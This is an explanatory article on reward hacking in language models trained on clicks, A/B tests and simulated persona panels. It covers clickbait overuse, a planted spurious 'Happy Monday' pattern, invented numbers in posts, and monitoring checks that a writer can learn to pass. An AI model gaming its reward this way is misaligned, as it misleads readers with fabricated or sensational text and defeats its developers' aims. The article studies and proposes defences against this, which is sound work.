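According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), aggressive training against an imperfect score "inevitably" harms true quality once the trained model has moved far enough from its starting point. The bell-curve model shows that this harm is not mathematically inevitable, because it depends on the predictor making worse errors on unfamiliar text, which is reasonable to expect.

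*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a fall of this kind in legal reasoning, where researchers can check the answers. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, the average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. In a separate comparison of the model before and after training on 320 questions, it went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on four. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

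Nobody seems to have published a comparable curve for headlines. Producing one would require testing the writer on real readers at several points during training. Meta and Baidu each reported live results for a finished writer, and both writers got more clicks than one trained by imitation. Those results don't show whether a shorter training run would have led to even more clicks.

### "Shocking" in 44% of headlines

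Standard fine-tuning on A/B tests can make a headline writer overuse clickbait, even without a separate predictor. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) introduces another way to fine-tune a headline writer on A/B tests and compares it with standard fine-tuning on Upworthy data. The study's latest abstract, titled *From What Works to Why It Works*, reports that standard fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Sudhir's slides about the same work report that ordinary DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. The writer also overused five words in particular and almost stopped using words outside the 500 most common.

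An increase this large doesn't require "shocking" to be a strong predictor of clicks. If DPO reaches its ideal solution, it multiplies the odds that the writer uses a word by

exp(L/β),

where L is the log-odds that a headline with the word beats one without it, and β controls how far the writer may move from the original. Suppose headlines with "shocking" won 61.5% of their comparisons, so that L is 0.47, and β is 0.1, a common setting. The odds would then grow about 110-fold, from 1 in 142 to roughly 3 in 4, and "shocking" would appear in 44% of headlines. Wang and colleagues may have used another β, and real training rarely reaches the ideal solution, but the example shows how a modest preference can turn into a habit.

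If "shocking" did win 61.5% of the time, the writer learned something true about individual headlines. But the people who clicked on those headlines were presumably not visiting a site where almost half of the headlines promised something shocking. The word may attract attention partly because it is rare, and a test of one headline against another can't measure its effect once it is common.

The predictor's preference could also be due to luck. A word that won eight of the 13 pairs it appeared in would have a win rate of 61.5%, but a word with no effect on readers would do at least that well 29% of the time. Training on thousands of pairs averages out luck for common features such as length, but much less for rare words.

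A single pair of headlines can contain very little evidence. In an example from Sudhir's slides, Upworthy tested two headlines on an article about the death penalty. One got 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions and the other got 26 from 2,974, which the slides describe as a 38% higher CTR from framing. The difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, so a repeat of the test could easily have reversed it. A writer trained on this pair would still learn to prefer the second headline.

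The archive is public, so anyone could check which explanation fits by counting how many tests included a headline with "shocking" and how often those headlines won.

### Giving the writer reasons

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the writer with a written list of reasons why headlines work. They build the list from the A/B tests:

- A language model looks at small batches of headline pairs and proposes reasons why the winners won, such as curiosity, a clear protagonist or details that matter to the audience.
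- The researchers check each proposed reason by measuring how it affects the quality of generated headlines across all the training data.
- A search then finds the combination of reasons that works best.

The writer is given this list during fine-tuning. In ordinary DPO, a larger β keeps the writer closer to the original model but doesn't affect which habits it learns. The list is supposed to steer the writer towards headlines that fit the stated reasons, so that it can attribute a win to, say, a clear protagonist instead of the word "shocking".

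The study used 23,437 tested headlines. Human evaluators preferred the guided writer's headlines 38% of the time and the standard writer's 31.5% of the time. If the remaining 30.5% were ties, the guided writer won about 55% of the comparisons that had a winner. It also used less clickbait and hyperbole and a wider vocabulary, although the researchers had not targeted any of these directly. Neither penalising clickbait directly nor using reasons supplied by human experts improved all the measures at once.

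The evaluators chose the headlines they preferred, and the preferences of the students in Ye and colleagues' surveys did not predict clicks. The evaluators may therefore have chosen better-written headlines that would get no more clicks than the others. A publisher might still want those headlines, but it would need an A/B test of the two writers to learn how the headlines affect clicks.

### Happy Monday

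In an experiment, Loghmani planted a misleading pattern in answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a forum where users vote on answers to questions about university life. Answers posted on Mondays got higher scores than those on Fridays, probably because more people visited the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer. The greeting didn't make the answers more helpful, but it was now correlated with higher scores.

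Loghmani first trained a small language model to imitate the answers, then used DPO to train it on pairs in which one answer had outscored the other. Both versions answered 3,000 new questions.

| Model | Answers with "Happy" | Answers with "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained to imitate answers | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Then trained on preferred answers | 21.2% | 11.8% |

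The imitation model used "Happy" about as often as the training answers did, since roughly one in seven came from a Monday. Training on preferences raised the word's use by more than half, though the pairs only slightly favored Mondays. In pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a win rate of 52%. Even if all the pairs were independent, an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

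The formula used for "shocking" fits this result fairly well. Loghmani set β to 0.1, so a win rate of 52% should multiply the odds of "Happy" by about 2.2 and raise its share from 13.7% to about 25%. The actual share was 21.2%. A preference too weak to distinguish from luck can therefore noticeably change a writer's output.

In headlines, the equivalent of the greeting might be a topic that was in the news during a month with many clicks. A publisher that trains on A/B tests avoids this problem, but one that trains on ordinary records has to correct for it.

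### Subtracting the effect of popularity

Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, assumes that an article's result is the sum of the effect of the text, the effect of outside factors, and random noise. It estimates the effect of the outside factors, subtracts it from the results, and trains the reward model on what remains. The estimate uses an instrumental variable, something that changes the outside factor but has no other connection to the result.

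Loghmani tested the method on sports articles with made-up rewards. The reward was higher for headlines with positive sentiment, which stood for quality, and for headlines on popular topics. Articles about East Coast teams were the most popular. In one version, popularity was unrelated to sentiment. In the other, sad stories were so much more popular that the observed reward was slightly higher for negative headlines. The table shows the average sentiment of 3,000 generated headlines and how many of them mentioned an East Coast team.

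| What the writer learned from | Sentiment, popularity unrelated | East Coast mentions | Sentiment, sad stories popular | East Coast mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.48 | 613 | 0.48 | 613 |
| Uncorrected reward | 0.73 | 1,190 | 0.49 | 1,119 |
| Reward model that also sees popularity | 0.82 | 499 | 0.52 | 808 |
| Corrected reward | 0.84 | 531 | 0.85 | 490 |
| True quality plus noise | 0.88 | 466 | 0.88 | 466 |

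With the uncorrected reward, the writer mentioned East Coast teams almost twice as often as the imitation model did. When sad stories were popular, it also learned almost nothing about sentiment. With the corrected reward, the writer came close to a writer trained on true quality in both versions.

The correction works only for outside factors that the publisher has recorded. Loghmani also built the rewards to match the method's assumption that the effects are additive, so the results show that the method can work but not how well it would work on real clicks.

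### Posts written for twenty personas

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two writers, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the choices of a persona panel, as a publisher without click records might do. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

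GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 personas, each described in a short biography. The paper's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. For each news article, the writer produced two posts, and El and Zou prompted GPT-4o-mini to read both as each persona and choose which to like. They then fine-tuned the writer on the post that most personas chose. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained the writer to predict the personas' comments on the posts.

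El and Zou looked for false claims by asking GPT-4o whether each post contained numbers or other quantitative claims missing from the article. They call such posts disinformation. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained writer's post gave the number as 80.

| Writer of social media posts | Wins against its untrained version | Disinformation before training | Disinformation after training |
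|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chosen posts | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, chosen posts | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou's abstract reports a best result of a 7.5% engagement boost with 188.6% more disinformation. The boost is a win rate of 57.5%, or 7.5 points above a tie. GPT-4o-mini judged the posts, and no real people's likes or clicks were measured. Posts with disinformation rose from 17 to about 49 out of 1,024 after training. For Llama, the number fell from about 80 to 57.

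These rates vary even without training. El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This change should not have affected the untrained writers, but Qwen's disinformation rate was 2.70% instead of 1.66%, and Llama's was 5.86% instead of 7.78%. Llama's apparent improvement from training is not much larger than this difference between two sets of untrained posts. Qwen's increase is about three times as large as its variation, so it is more convincing. With the demographic personas, text feedback again raised Qwen's rate, to 4.79%, but training on chosen posts alone lowered it slightly.

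Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased more consistently, becoming more common with both writers, both training methods and both kinds of persona. Some of the increases were tiny. Text feedback raised Llama's rate of misleading pitches by 14%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. The abstract also combines figures from different writers. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama trained with text feedback, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation came from Qwen trained on chosen statements.

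El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people. They showed pairs of pitches for 49 products to two groups and kept the answers of the 38 people who passed attention checks. One pitch in each pair came from the original Llama and the other from Llama trained with text feedback. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), people said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy, which is very close to the 55.9% win rate among the personas. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the paper's p-value of 0.00016 implies, because El and Zou treated all the judgments as independent even though each pair of pitches received about 19 of them.

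The test shows that training on a persona panel can produce text that real people prefer, despite the panel's poor record on Upworthy headlines. It doesn't show that people preferred pitches with misleading claims, because at a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have contained any.

### Do readers reward the invented numbers?

The personas who judged the news posts never saw the articles, so they had no way to penalise false numbers. Real people scrolling past a post are in the same position. If they also prefer posts with invented numbers, the problem is using likes as the reward, and a more realistic panel wouldn't fix it. If only GPT-4o-mini prefers them, the panel's choices don't match those of real readers. No people judged the posts in El and Zou's experiment, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

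*PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes phone notifications about videos at Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company. It reports that mentioning a pop idol or a specific number often makes people much more likely to click. Numbers written in digits also raised clicks at Upworthy. A predictor that scores such text highly is therefore right about clicks. But when a video contains no idol or striking number, a writer trained on the score can still raise its reward by making one up. The Kuaishou researchers tried DPO and reinforcement learning but decided not to use them for now because they could lead to invented content. They don't report how often this happened.

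People who write for attention may distort findings by leaving information out. Serra-Garcia ran online experiments in which writers had incentives to attract attention to scientific findings. They passed on less information but no more false claims. Interested readers looked for more information and ended up knowing more. Most did not look further, and they knew less and had more biased beliefs than readers of texts written without those incentives. The result is only partly reassuring about trained models, since a person may avoid lying for reasons that a click reward doesn't include. El and Zou's check for new numbers would also miss this kind of distortion, because leaving information out adds no numbers.

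### Has anyone measured real clicks?

No published study seems to have trained a writer against a prompted language model and then measured real clicks. El and Zou's training comes closest, but they measured simulated choices and what people said they would buy. Jiang and colleagues measured real clicks on Facebook, and Chen and colleagues did so at Baidu, but both teams used reward models trained on clicks. Jung and An say their click-trained predictor could serve as a reward model, but that this is untested.

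Older work has the same gap. *Attractive or Faithful?* (Song, Shuai and colleagues, 2020) trained a headline generator to score well on a popularity predictor. Human raters found its headlines more attractive than those of earlier systems and about as faithful to the article, but the researchers did not test them on a website.

A direct test would train two copies of the same headline writer, one against a language model prompted to pick the winning headline and the other against a model trained on click data, then compare both with the original writer in A/B tests. If the prompted model's preference for question headlines carried over, the first copy would write more of them and get fewer clicks than the second. The test should also count headlines that make claims missing from the article, because both copies could get more clicks than the original and still be less accurate.

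### Keeping the errors small

Kuaishou avoids training against the score and uses it only to choose among drafts. Its reward model picks the notification with the higher CTR in 73.6% of pairs. Accuracy ranges from 70% in the quarter of pairs with the narrowest gaps to 79% in the quarter with the widest. In a live test, notifications from the new system had a 14.1% higher CTR than the ones they replaced, which came from a much larger model. The new system also had a new writer, so the gain can't all be attributed to the selection step. Choosing among drafts doesn't guarantee that the text is true. If one of ten drafts contains an invented idol, that draft may well get the highest score.

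*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists several ways to limit the damage when developers train against a score. They can stop training early, cap the reward so that very high scores earn little extra, or penalise text that looks unlike the reward model's training data. These measures make sense against the headline with six "I"s, which is unusual and gets an extreme score. They would do little about a post that says 80 people died instead of 78, because it looks ordinary.

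Fresh clicks can show where a predictor is wrong. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) defines its goal as the click-through rate of the generated text minus that of human-written text for the same product, both measured on real users. Clicks on the writer's own drafts cover the kind of text missing from older records. A publisher could add these clicks to the training data after each round and would soon find out if readers had tired of the word "shocking". More click data would not help, however, if readers like the invented details.

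To address that problem, developers can add a reward for something other than clicks. *Interactor* (2026) trains a writer of search advertisements on a click prediction together with a language model's judgment of whether the text matches the page it links to. That judgment agreed with human annotators on more than 80% of 200 examples, but it may be wrong in up to a fifth of cases, and training can exploit those mistakes just as it exploits a click predictor's. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, extend DPO to several goals, so that a news writer can become more engaging while respecting editorial aims and without making the content more polarising. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* lets an editor adjust the balance after training by asking for a plainer or more engaging version of the same headline.

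While the writer trains, a publisher could also easily track its share of headlines with question marks, its most common words and how often it uses numbers that don't appear in the article, and compare these with the original writer's. A rise in "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7% would be easy to spot. El and Zou also suggest using such checks during training to suppress bad outputs, though they warn that no set of checks covers every way a text can mislead. A publisher who does this should keep some checks out of the training, because a writer can learn to pass the ones that affect its reward.
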